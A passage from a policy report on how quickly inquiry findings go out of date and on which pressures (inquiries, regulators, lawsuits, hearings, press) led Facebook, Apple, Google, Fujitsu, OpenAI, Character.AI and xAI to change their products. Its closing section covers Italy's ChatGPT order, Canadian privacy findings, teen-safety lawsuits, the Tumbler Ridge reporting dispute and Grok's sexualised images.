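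Only 4 per cent of the reviews needed an update within a year of the reviewers' last search for trials, against 15 per cent within a year of publication. So a good deal of the ageing happened while the reviewers were writing and the journals were processing the manuscripts. Public inquiries have the same problem on a larger scale, because they spend nearly half their time writing the report, according to National Audit Office figures. If a 40-month inquiry takes no new evidence while the report is being written, its newest evidence will be a year and a half old when the report appears.

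Findings also go out of date faster in some subjects than in others. Reviews of heart and circulation treatments went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the rest, perhaps because researchers run so many trials in that field. Reviews whose trials had conflicting results went out of date at about twice the rate of others. Findings about AI would probably be among the fastest to go out of date, for both reasons.

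People may not revise a report even when they know it will go out of date. In August 2020, the 7,931 reviews in the Cochrane database, a leading collection, had a median age of 5.3 years, according to *Most Cochrane reviews have not been updated for more than 5 years*. By the 2007 estimate, a review of that age has nearly an even chance of being out of date.

The medical figure of 5.5 years is probably too generous for AI. A drug stays the same, so a review of it goes out of date only if the evidence changes. AI models are withdrawn, recent Claude models after about a year, and a finding about a withdrawn model no longer describes anything in use, however sound the evidence was. The tests used to assess models also go out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, notes that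 leading AI benchmarks often "saturate" within two years, meaning that models score so well that the test can no longer tell them apart. It adds that if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s, even annual assessments will be too slow.

Most of an inquiry's findings, however, differ from the narrow numerical claims that a systematic review makes about a treatment. A finding that a company refused to answer questions, for example, has no effect size that the next trial could overturn.

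### Which findings last

Findings about specific model versions should go out of date first, and the Australian inquiry has several. To show how little developers disclosed, the committee cited scores from an index that Stanford University researchers had published in May 2024: 49 out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 47 for Google's Gemini and 41 for Amazon's Titan. Those scores describe the three models only as they were at one moment. The committee's examples of general-purpose AI were already out of date when its report was published, because they came from a May 2022 paper. They included Gopher and Chinchilla, research models that most Australians had never been able to use.

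The record of what the companies would not tell the committee has stayed useful much longer, because new models do not make it out of date. Amazon told senators "we don't disclose specific sources of our training data". Google, asked which of 28 listed products had supplied user data for training, replied that it trained only on publicly available data. Meta confirmed that it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but did not answer questions about private messages on WhatsApp and Messenger. Two years later, another parliamentary committee was still asking for a way to get creators paid for training material, with penalties for companies that refuse, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

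Findings about missing powers last too. Recommendation 12 asked the government to carry out what a royal commission had recommended in 2023 after Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. Recommendation 11 repeated a proposal from a 2022 review of privacy law. Both were still open in 2026. Findings about incentives also last. The Lords' worry about a few companies controlling the data applies at least as well to the companies that now build the largest models.

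It is harder to tell whether findings about organisational failure stay current, because none of these inquiries looked closely inside an AI company. The best evidence that they do comes from outside AI, such as the Lakanal House inquest, whose findings about fire safety were still usable four years later. An AI developer's habits may not last that long. These companies reorganise often, and a criticism of how one of them tested its models in 2024 could be unfair by 2026.

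Several cases don't fit the sorting. The American commission's advice on chipmaking machines was highly technical, but it lasted because chip factories take years to build and very few companies can make the machines. Leveson's view of how readers treat the internet concerned social habits rather than any product version, yet it was doubtful from the start. The assumption that an AI system has one main purpose shaped whole schemes of regulation, then failed within months of AIDA's report. How long a finding lasts seems to depend on how fast its subject changes, whether or not the subject is technical. Model versions are the fastest-changing subject an AI inquiry is likely to study.

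A finding that powers are missing can also stay current for longer than a finding that they are sufficient. The Senate committee concluded that existing law was not enough, which stays true until somebody fills the gap. In April 2026 the government took the view that existing laws could remain the foundation, and one incident undermined much of that view within seven months. Senators McGrath and Reynolds took a similar risk when they inferred that AI disinformation was "unlikely to be an imminent risk" to Australian democracy. They relied on the committee's finding that AI apparently made little difference to the 2024 US vote, which covered only one election and the tools of that year. The government's taskforce found no AI interference with the running of Australia's 2025 election, so they were right that time, but the risk needs to be reassessed with each new generation of tools.

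A finding can also last because it is vague. Recommendation 13 was for a "coordinated, holistic approach" to AI infrastructure that would be sustainable and in the national interest. It is hard to think of a new model that would make that wrong. The opposition supported the recommendation and the government accepted it.

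## Did earlier inquiries change what technology companies did?

Companies seldom admit that an inquiry made them change a product, so outsiders have to infer the cause. They can look at when the change came, how the company explained it, how closely it matches what the inquiry recommended, and what else could have caused it, such as a lawsuit, a news story or a new law.

A House of Commons committee probably deserves little of the credit for the closure of Onavo, a Facebook app that promised safer browsing. On 18 February 2019 the committee criticised Facebook for using the app to study which other apps people used, and three days later Facebook said it would close Onavo. But Apple had already forced the app out of its store, and in January the news site TechCrunch had reported that Facebook was paying teenagers and adults to install a similar one.

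A company's own explanation for a change also needs care, because a company under pressure would usually rather call the change routine. A close match between the change and what the inquiry recommended is stronger evidence, especially if the change is costly or unusual. If a company makes the same change in every country, one country's inquiry is less likely to be the reason.

Often one can say at most that an inquiry was one cause among several. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 pieces of research and noted that people may have dealt with many of the issues by other means before an inquiry ends. It also concluded that researchers do not yet thoroughly understand how inquiries bring about change.

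### Facebook and the House of Commons

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, which criticised Onavo, opened an inquiry into disinformation in September 2017. It heard from 73 witnesses before publishing its final report, *Disinformation and 'fake news'*, in February 2019. Facebook became the inquiry's main subject after March 2018, when newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of the site's users.

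That April the committee questioned Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer. Julian Knight, a Conservative MP, called the company a "morality-free zone", as Fortune (2018) reported. Schroepfer promised that by June British users would be able to see every advert that a page was running. He also promised that by the local elections of May 2019 Facebook would verify political advertisers, show who had paid for each advert and keep the adverts in a searchable archive for seven years.

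Facebook may have planned to introduce these measures in Britain anyway. According to the BBC's *Facebook to vet UK political ads for May 2019 local elections*, the company had already promised similar measures in the United States, and it had launched the tool for viewing a page's adverts in Canada the previous October. The hearing may only have led Facebook to set a date for Britain. The committee's recommendations cannot have been the cause, since the first ones came three months later.

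Internal documents had a more obvious effect. In November 2018 the committee's chair, Damian Collins, used Parliament's powers to obtain Facebook papers that a California court had sealed. They came from the founder of Six4Three, an app maker that was suing Facebook there. Some of the papers were about apps that competed with Facebook. Since January 2013 the company had barred app makers from using its platform to promote, or send user data to, any product that copied one of Facebook's main features. When Twitter launched the video app Vine that month, a Facebook executive proposed cutting off the tool that let Vine's users find their Facebook friends, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved.

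Facebook dropped the rule on 4 December 2018, and Collins published about 250 pages of the papers the next day. Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) described the rule as an "out-of-date policy" that the company was removing as part of an ongoing review. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2021) sued Facebook as an illegal monopoly, it said the company had dropped the rule because it expected the documents to bring public scrutiny. The FTC was not a neutral party, but its explanation fits the dates better. Facebook had kept the rule for almost six years, then dropped it the day before publication, when it knew that the committee had the papers.

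Facebook conceded little else. It defended giving some apps special access, calling this common practice. Zuckerberg refused three invitations to testify, but responded to the documents on his Facebook page within four hours of their publication.

In its final report, the committee asked for a compulsory code of ethics and an independent regulator, funded by a levy on technology companies, that could demand information from them and take them to court. It also wanted a public archive of political adverts that neither the advertising industry nor the parties controlled. By December 2019, Facebook (2019) had agreed with the committee in a letter that Britain needed new rules for digital campaigning, but it built its own advert archive.

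Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, more than four and a half years after the report. The Act gave Ofcom, the communications regulator, powers much like those the committee had described. But ministers had promised legislation in May 2018, before the committee's first report, so the MPs were pressing for a policy that was already under way.

The FTC's action against Facebook is an even stronger alternative explanation for changes to how the company handled personal data. In July 2019 the FTC (2019) sued Facebook for breaking a 2012 privacy order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new controls. The committee had also concluded that Facebook had broken its agreement with the FTC, but the FTC had opened its own investigation nearly a year before the committee reached that conclusion.

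### Four chief executives before Congress

In June 2019 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives began investigating whether Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were abusing their power over competitors. It gathered nearly 1.3 million documents, and in July 2020 it questioned all four chief executives at one hearing. That October the Democratic staff published a report of about 450 pages, which proposed separating the companies' platforms from businesses that competed on them, stopping the companies from favouring their own products, and presuming that any further acquisition by them was unlawful.

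The companies did not have to do any of this unless Congress passed a law. Congress mostly didn't, and no company split itself up. The House Judiciary Committee approved a set of bills in June 2021, but the most important ones never reached a vote of the full House. In December 2022 Congress passed two smaller measures, which raised the fees for large mergers and let state attorneys general keep their antitrust cases in the court where they had filed them.

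Apple made the change that looks most like a response to the report. Six weeks after it came out, the company said it would cut its App Store commission from 30 to 15 per cent for app makers earning up to $1 million a year. The House staff had criticised the commission at length. But the European Commission had opened an investigation in June, and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had sued Apple over the commission in August. Apple presented the cut as help for small businesses during the pandemic.

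At the Epic trial in 2021, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, that the commission cut seemed to result from the pressure of investigations and lawsuits. Cook maintained that the reason was the pandemic. The cut was popular and cost Apple little, because Apple kept the full rate for the biggest apps, which bring in most of the money. The House investigation was probably one of several pressures, and there is no good way to measure how much it contributed.

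Amazon's case shows the limits of a hearing without the power to punish. Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, told the subcommittee that he could not guarantee that employees had never broken a company policy against using individual sellers' data to help Amazon's own products. The House committee later asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Amazon had obstructed its inquiry. In December 2022, Amazon gave the European Commission, which could otherwise have fined it, a binding promise not to use such data.

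### Australia makes platforms pay for news

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), a regulator, started its Digital Platforms Inquiry in December 2017 on the treasurer's instructions. The government released the final report in July 2019. Ministers supported six of its 23 recommendations in full and ten in principle, noted five and rejected two.

The ACCC had found that news publishers depended on Google and Facebook too much to bargain with them as equals. It recommended that each company draw up a code of conduct for dealing with publishers. Ministers first asked for a voluntary code. In April 2020, as the pandemic sharply cut newspapers' advertising income, they told the ACCC to write a compulsory one that would include payment for news. This went further than the inquiry had recommended.

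Google and Facebook both fought the bill. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia. On 18 February 2021 Facebook blocked news for its Australian users, and also took down the pages of some health and emergency services. The government softened the bill, Parliament passed it on 25 February, and Facebook restored news the next day. Under the law, the treasurer can designate a platform, which must then bargain with publishers. If they cannot agree on a price, an arbitrator has to choose one side's final offer.

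At first, the treasurer did not need to designate any company. By late 2022 Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, had signed more than 30 deals with Australian publishers. Both had begun paying some publishers in other countries, so they might have signed a few deals in Australia anyway. But Google resisted for months, then reached agreements with several of the largest Australian publishers in the days before the law passed. Of the changes in these five cases, this is the one the companies would have been least likely to make without an inquiry.

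Meta still chose whom to pay. It refused deals with SBS, a public broadcaster, and The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics. On 1 March 2024 it announced that it would not renew any of its Australian deals, reportedly worth about A$70 million a year. The company said news made up less than 3 per cent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds.

The treasurer could have designated Meta, but Meta could have responded by blocking news again. It had blocked news in Canada in August 2023 in response to a similar law, and had not restored it. In December 2024 the Australian government proposed to get around this problem by charging large platforms whether or not they carried news, and letting them reduce the charge by making deals with publishers.

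The ACCC's analysis was sound in 2019, when Facebook wanted news on its site, but the law depended on Facebook continuing to want it. Checking this again before the first deals ran out might have helped, and the ACCC was well placed to do so because it was by then reporting on digital platforms every six months.

Other recommendations took longer. The ACCC wanted people to be able to sue for serious invasions of privacy, and Australia created that right in a law passed in late 2024. The right took effect in June 2025, almost six years after the report.

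### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. At the inquest in September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, which Meta owns, and some 2,100 of them concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest, a site for collecting pictures, had emailed her suggestions for more images about depression.

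Pinterest's witness apologised and accepted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it. Meta's witness apologised for some posts that had broken Instagram's rules, but defended many of the others.

Two weeks later Walker wrote to both companies, and to Snap, Twitter and the government, using his power as coroner to require a reply. He was concerned that the sites did not check users' ages at sign-up, did not separate children from adults, and gave parents no way to see or control what a child was viewing. He suggested that the government consider separate platforms for children and adults.

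Instagram announced its biggest change on self-harm more than three and a half years before the inquest. In January 2019 Molly's father, Ian Russell, told the BBC that he believed Instagram had helped kill his daughter. The health secretary wrote to the companies, and on 7 February Instagram said it would ban graphic images of self-harm. Press coverage and political pressure therefore explain the change much better than the inquest does.

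Changes came slowly after the inquest. In January 2024 Meta said it would hide posts about self-harm from teenagers, even posts by people they followed. That September it introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default and give parents some control. These changes match Walker's concerns fairly well, but the inquest may not have been their only cause. More than 40 US states had sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to young users, the Online Safety Act had become law that same month, and Meta made the changes in several countries.

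Pinterest made the accounts of under-16s private in 2023, after NBC News reported that men were collecting pictures of young girls on the site. Walker had examined a different problem.

Neither company created a separate platform for children. Meta had been developing one, Instagram Kids, but paused it in September 2021 after parents, politicians and campaigners objected. A year later, a coroner suggested that governments consider such platforms.

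It is also uncertain how well the new protections work. In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and a group of academics and campaigners tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. They judged 30 of them ineffective or no longer available, which Meta disputed.

The Russell family's experience had a more direct effect on the law. They had struggled for years to get Molly's data from the companies, and campaigned with other bereaved parents for a remedy. The Online Safety Act now lets Ofcom demand information about a dead child's online activity on a coroner's behalf.

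### Fujitsu and the Post Office

The Japanese company Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the accounting software behind the Post Office prosecutions. The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, began in 2021. The High Court had already ruled in December 2019 that Horizon's bugs could make money appear to be missing, so the inquiry did not have to establish that.

In January 2024 Paul Patterson, the head of Fujitsu's European business, told Williams's inquiry that people had known about bugs and errors, at one level or another, from the start. He apologised for the company's part in the prosecutions.

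The same week, Patterson told a parliamentary committee that Fujitsu had a moral obligation to contribute to the victims' compensation. The company also promised not to bid for new government work while the inquiry continued, except with existing customers or where there was an agreed need for its services.

Fujitsu probably made its offer in January because of a television drama. ITV had broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, about the scandal, in the first week of the month, and within days the prime minister promised a law to quash the convictions. Fujitsu had made no such offer in almost three years of the inquiry. The inquiry is probably why Patterson could not plausibly deny the company's responsibility, since the evidence was already public.

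Fujitsu said it would decide how much to contribute to victims' compensation once the inquiry had finished. When Williams published the first volume of his report in July 2025, the government had paid victims more than £1 billion, but Fujitsu had not said how much it would pay. The inquiry's slowness benefited the company by delaying that decision. Williams recommended that Fujitsu, the Post Office and the government publish plans by the end of October 2025 for a restorative justice programme, which would bring victims together with those responsible.

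Meanwhile the branches were still using Horizon, and the Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to support it despite the scandal, because the software was so difficult to replace.

### How the pressure reached the companies

The five cases show at least five ways an inquiry can affect a company's behaviour. These differ considerably in speed and in what they cost the company.

| Route | Example | How soon | Result |
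|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of internal documents | Facebook's rule against rival apps | A day before publication | Facebook dropped the rule |
| Embarrassment at a hearing | Fujitsu's evidence to MPs | The same day | A promise to contribute, with no sum |
| A recommendation turned into law | Australian payments for news | 19 months after the report | More than 30 deals, though Meta later withdrew |
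| Evidence reused in court | The ACCC's case against Google over location data | 37 months after the report | A penalty of A$60 million |
| Compensation | Fujitsu and the Horizon victims | Unpaid four years into the inquiry | The government paid instead |

Documents brought the fastest change because Facebook could anticipate the story and act before it was published. But Facebook gave up little by dropping the rule. As far as the FTC could show in its lawsuit, the company had last used it against a competitor years earlier. The FTC warned that Facebook would probably bring the rule back once scrutiny had passed, but in January 2022 the judge dismissed that part of the case, partly because Facebook had abandoned the policy in 2018. The judge ruled for Meta on the rest of the case in November 2025.

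That lawsuit is also a reason not to assume that an inquiry led to a court case just because similar evidence appears in both. Zuckerberg's emails about buying competitors, which the House subcommittee made public, closely resemble those in the FTC's complaint. But the FTC had its own investigation and its own power to demand documents, so it might have brought the same case without Congress.

The ACCC's path was more direct because the same body ran the inquiry and brought the lawsuit. It had examined Google's collection of location data during the inquiry and sued three months after the report. Google had already corrected the misleading screens by December 2018, four months after the Associated Press exposed the practice. The court case therefore punished Google for earlier conduct, and news coverage is the more likely reason it stopped.

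Hearings mostly produced statements. Some were valuable, since Patterson's admissions and Bezos's inability to give a guarantee would have been hard to get any other way. Goodwin and colleagues describe research that divides accountability into making people answer for what they did and enforcing a remedy. Inquiries are good at the first but weak at the second. The companies here mostly made major concessions only when a regulator, court or legislature was about to force them to.

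People can also take what they learned from an inquiry into a more powerful job. Lina Khan worked for the House subcommittee on its investigation and became chair of the FTC in June 2021. Under Khan, the FTC rewrote its complaint against Facebook after the judge dismissed the first version.

### How often governments adopt recommendations

Between 1990 and 2024, 54 British inquiries made 3,175 recommendations, according to Institute for Government figures cited in the Solicitors Journal. Nobody has tracked them all. A 2017 study by the institute found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries started since 1990 (Kirkaldy, 2017, *Aftermath of public inquiries "being neglected", warns Institute for Government*).

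The usual figure for Britain comes from the Thirlwall Inquiry, whose lawyers reviewed earlier investigations into healthcare and found that 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations, or about 22 per cent, had been adopted (Thirlwall Inquiry, 2024). They counted a recommendation as adopted if they found public evidence that someone had carried it out. They did not count it if the government had rejected it, the work was unfinished, or there was too little evidence either way. So the other 78 per cent are not all failures, and some participants in the inquiry argued that the real record was considerably better.

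Health officials later reviewed the table and added a category for work still in progress. Their entries on the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where a 2001 inquiry found poor care of children with heart conditions, show how hard it is to classify recommendations. The inquiry recommended a professional regulator for hospital managers, but the government preferred a code of conduct. By 2024 a new government had promised to regulate managers, and officials marked the recommendation "superseded". They also cautioned, in the update published by the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024), that an "implemented" recommendation had not necessarily worked equally well everywhere.

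Other counts differ considerably. An Australian study of 288 recommendations from 67 earlier inquiries found that governments and other bodies had carried out 48 per cent in full and 16 per cent in part, and had not implemented 21 per cent, according to the Child Abuse Royal Commission's *Royal Commission releases implementation report*. The rate for full adoption alone is more than double Thirlwall's, but the researchers also consulted public servants, who may have known of changes that a search of public documents would miss. The gap between the two figures probably reflects differences in method as much as differences between the countries.

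All these counts give a trivial recommendation the same weight as a major one. They also include actions that a government would have taken without the inquiry, as when the Australian Senate asked ministers to "continue" to consult. And they leave out changes made before any recommendation, such as Facebook's decision to drop its rule against rival apps, which is among the best-supported effects in the five cases.

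### The case that inquiries work better than people think

Alastair Stark, a political scientist at the University of Queensland, has studied inquiries held after crises in countries with British-style parliaments. Stark told the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee that these inquiries have had a "massive influence" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). They usually produce many small changes to procedures and equipment, which make the next flood or fire easier to manage but attract little attention.

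Critics point out that the same disasters keep happening. Stark responds that governments often do learn from an inquiry but later forget. Ministers and officials move on, and after a few years the new arrangements decay. On this view, the remedy is to protect what an inquiry has achieved rather than to run a better inquiry.

Stark limited the claim to inquiries that follow crises, and thought governments were most comfortable responding to natural disasters, for which nobody blames them. The record of other inquiries is worse. Stark, Punter and Zarrabi tracked 444 recommendations from six Australian royal commissions of this century and concluded that governments had not extensively implemented them. Both findings can be right, because a minister can buy more fire engines without admitting fault, but a royal commission on a political scandal may ask ministers to act against their own interests.

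A technology company facing an inquiry is more like the minister in the scandal, because it is usually being asked to give up money, data or control. Nathan Critch, a researcher at the University of Birmingham, told the same Lords committee that inquiries are better at fine-tuning existing practice than at changing an institution's basic approach. Most of the companies' changes were fine-tuning, such as labels on political adverts and a lower commission for small app makers. The House staff's proposal to separate the platforms from their other businesses, by contrast, would have changed how the companies make money.

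Still, an inquiry can influence policy even if nobody adopts its recommendations as written. In *Public inquiries and policy design*, Stark and Yates describe four things inquiries can do for policy: get a stalled issue moving, help policymakers learn, provide detailed plans for reforming organisations, and win public support for a change by involving the people it affects. Their example of the first is a 2011 Australian inquiry whose evidence on cost helped overcome political objections to a national disability insurance scheme. The ACCC did something similar for news payments. Its recommendation of negotiated codes failed, but it had persuaded ministers that publishers had a bargaining problem, and they chose a tougher solution.

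Stark's favourite reform is an independent monitor who checks progress and reports to parliament. Stark told the Lords that Australian monitors had achieved a 100 per cent success rate. That figure may overstate the monitors' effect, because it seems to cover only recommendations the government had already accepted, and a government that appoints a monitor probably means to act. But it fits the general experience that recommendations fail when nobody checks on them. Sir Michael Bichard, whose inquiry made 31 recommendations, informally reconvened it later to see what had happened to them.

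The wording of a recommendation also matters. *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations* (Ireton, 2025) advises inquiries to make fewer recommendations, test drafts on the people who would carry them out, and name who is responsible for each. An inquiry can name a private company, but British law does not oblige the company to reply. Meta and Pinterest therefore had a firmer duty to respond to a coroner than they would have had to respond to a public inquiry's recommendations.

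## What has made AI developers change their products since 2023?

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks in the spring of 2023, and OpenAI changed the product to restore access there. Canada's federal privacy commissioner began investigating ChatGPT that spring, but the findings came out in May 2026, when ChatGPT no longer used either of the models investigated.

In three later cases, about teenagers, threats of violence and sexualised images, pressure also came faster than findings. The same kinds of evidence as in the Facebook and Apple cases suggest what caused each change.

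### An Italian order and a Canadian investigation

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and users noticed the same day. On 30 March the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante objected to the breach, the use of personal data in training, and the lack of any age check. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day.

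On 11 April the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the order, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 39 days after the breach. By then OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and started asking Italian users to confirm their age.

The order almost certainly caused these changes, because they closely matched the conditions and OpenAI needed the Garante's agreement to reopen. On 25 April, OpenAI also introduced a worldwide setting that let users keep their chats out of training, but it is less clear that Italy caused this change. Canada had opened its investigation on 4 April and European regulators had formed a joint task force on 13 April, so OpenAI had other authorities to consider.

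The Garante took 583 days from the emergency order to reach a final decision, on 2 November 2024. That December it announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had used personal data for training without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on the alleged breaches, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). OpenAI had opened a European headquarters in Ireland in February 2024, and EU privacy law usually gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office.

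An order to run a media campaign about AI training was overturned along with the fine, according to Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026). The full investigation therefore left nothing to enforce, whereas the emergency order had changed ChatGPT within a month. At least one of the 2023 changes outlasted the fine, since users could still keep their chats out of training when the Canadian findings appeared.

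The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), produced with counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, came out on 6 May 2026, 1,128 days after the federal commissioner announced the first investigation. The commissioners accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but concluded that OpenAI had collected far too much personal information from the internet and other third parties to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

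The investigators had tested those two models between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, a year before the findings appeared. The commissioners did not assess later models, though they thought the findings might apply to any that OpenAI had developed similarly.

Although the investigation was slow, it had some effect before it ended. After gathering their evidence, the commissioners sent OpenAI a preliminary report with recommendations. OpenAI replied that it now used a tool to find and mask identifying details about private individuals in its training data. It applied its new measures only to later models, not to the two under investigation.

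This change went further than most of Italy's because the masking tool affects what a model learns from, while the Garante had mainly secured changes to the notices, forms and sign-up screens around ChatGPT. OpenAI may have had other reasons to build the tool, since several countries were asking about the same problem. The commissioners had to rely largely on the company's description because OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. Canada's privacy commissioner nevertheless called the company open and responsive, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*.

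### Teenagers, lawsuits and a Senate hearing

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on 22 October, 237 days later. Character.AI announced new safeguards the same day, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline when they mention self-harm. Such a feature takes more than a day to design and build, so the company had either already started work or knew that the lawsuit was coming.

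Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His family sued OpenAI on 26 August. That day OpenAI said it would soon introduce parental controls, and it launched them on 29 September, 34 days after the lawsuit.

Two official bodies acted between OpenAI's promise of the controls and their launch. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI, Character.AI and five other companies to explain how they protected children who use chatbots as companions. On 16 September Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Neither body caused OpenAI's decision, since the company had already promised the controls, but they may have discouraged it from delaying the launch.

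The hearing probably had more to do with another announcement, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made hours before it began. He said the company was building a system to estimate users' ages and give those who seemed to be under 18 a more restricted ChatGPT. OpenAI started rolling out the system in January 2026.

Character.AI made a more drastic change. On 29 October 2025 it said it would end open-ended conversations, its main feature, for under-18s by 25 November. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. More families had also sued in September, California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. Outsiders cannot tell which of these mattered most. The timing shows that Garcia's lawsuit was not enough by itself, since the change took effect 399 days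 after she sued.

How well these measures protect anyone is uncertain. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, bypassed OpenAI's parental controls in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. Two weeks after launching the controls, OpenAI said it planned to relax, at least for adults, some of the restrictions it had placed on ChatGPT for mental health reasons. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still listed the parental controls in April 2026, and stated that parents cannot read a teenager's conversations but may receive an alert if the system and human reviewers detect acute distress.

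By June 2026 several US states were investigating OpenAI over possible harm to users. According to Fortune (2026), the company responded that ChatGPT now offered "a more protective experience for minors". This statement describes what OpenAI has built but gives little evidence about whether fewer teenagers come to harm.

The lawsuits may not establish what part the chatbot played either. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no court will decide the question in those cases. A lawsuit can quickly expose a harm and put pressure on a company, even if it ends without findings.

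### When OpenAI tells the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. Ten days later, news outlets reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting, after its systems detected possible misuse, but had not told the police. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) was among the first reports.

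Canadian ministers met OpenAI's leaders on 24 February and said afterwards that they were disappointed that the company had presented no substantial new safety measures. They threatened to change the law quickly, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. On 26 February, six days after the story broke, OpenAI sent the ministers a letter with new commitments.

In the letter, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the company had already made its reporting rules more flexible several months earlier. The letter therefore does not support the impression these dates give, that ministers forced OpenAI to change the rules in under a week. In June 2025 reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning" in the account. Under the newer rules, a user might pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a method or a time, and OpenAI would report the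 same account if it found it today.

The reason for the earlier change is not public. Some OpenAI staff had wanted to alert the police in more than the usual 15 to 30 cases a year, while the legal team argued for users' privacy, according to Inshorts' summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*.

Ministers can more plausibly take credit for the direct contact point for Canadian police, which O'Leary said OpenAI was creating at the ministers' request. The company also promised to get better at spotting banned users who return. It had discovered that the shooter had opened a second account only after the police released the shooter's name.

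There is little evidence yet on whether the new rules work. The obvious measure would be how many users OpenAI reports to the police and how many of those turn out to be dangerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments, but neither figure measures this. British Columbia's government sued the company on 21 September, alleging that it never delivered the reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has tested that allegation.

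The official investigation has moved much more slowly. British Columbia's chief coroner announced an inquest on 3 March without setting a date, CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported. The inquest has to wait for the police to finish. The coroner has also said he cannot compel OpenAI to take part because it is based in the United States, according to Particle.news' *B.C. Orders Coroner's Inquest Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting*.

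*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI refused the province's request for the shooter's conversations. This is one reason to sue in California, where a court has power over the company. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims and their families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. But OpenAI has the conversations. When the province sued, 223 days after the shooting, the public still did not know what ChatGPT had said.

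### Grok and the threat of a ban

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on Musk's social network X. Over Christmas 2025, many people began asking it to undress women in photographs. AI Forensics, a research group, studied posts from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", Computer Weekly reported. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

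By 2 January the images were international news. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. On 9 January, X limited Grok's public image tool to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and by 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

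The change to Grok came 13 days after the problem was widely exposed and three days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Press coverage alone had not been enough to prompt it, since the news site 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women on request. The risk of losing access to countries is a more likely cause. Two countries had already blocked Grok, and PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) described X as facing a possible ban in Britain. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

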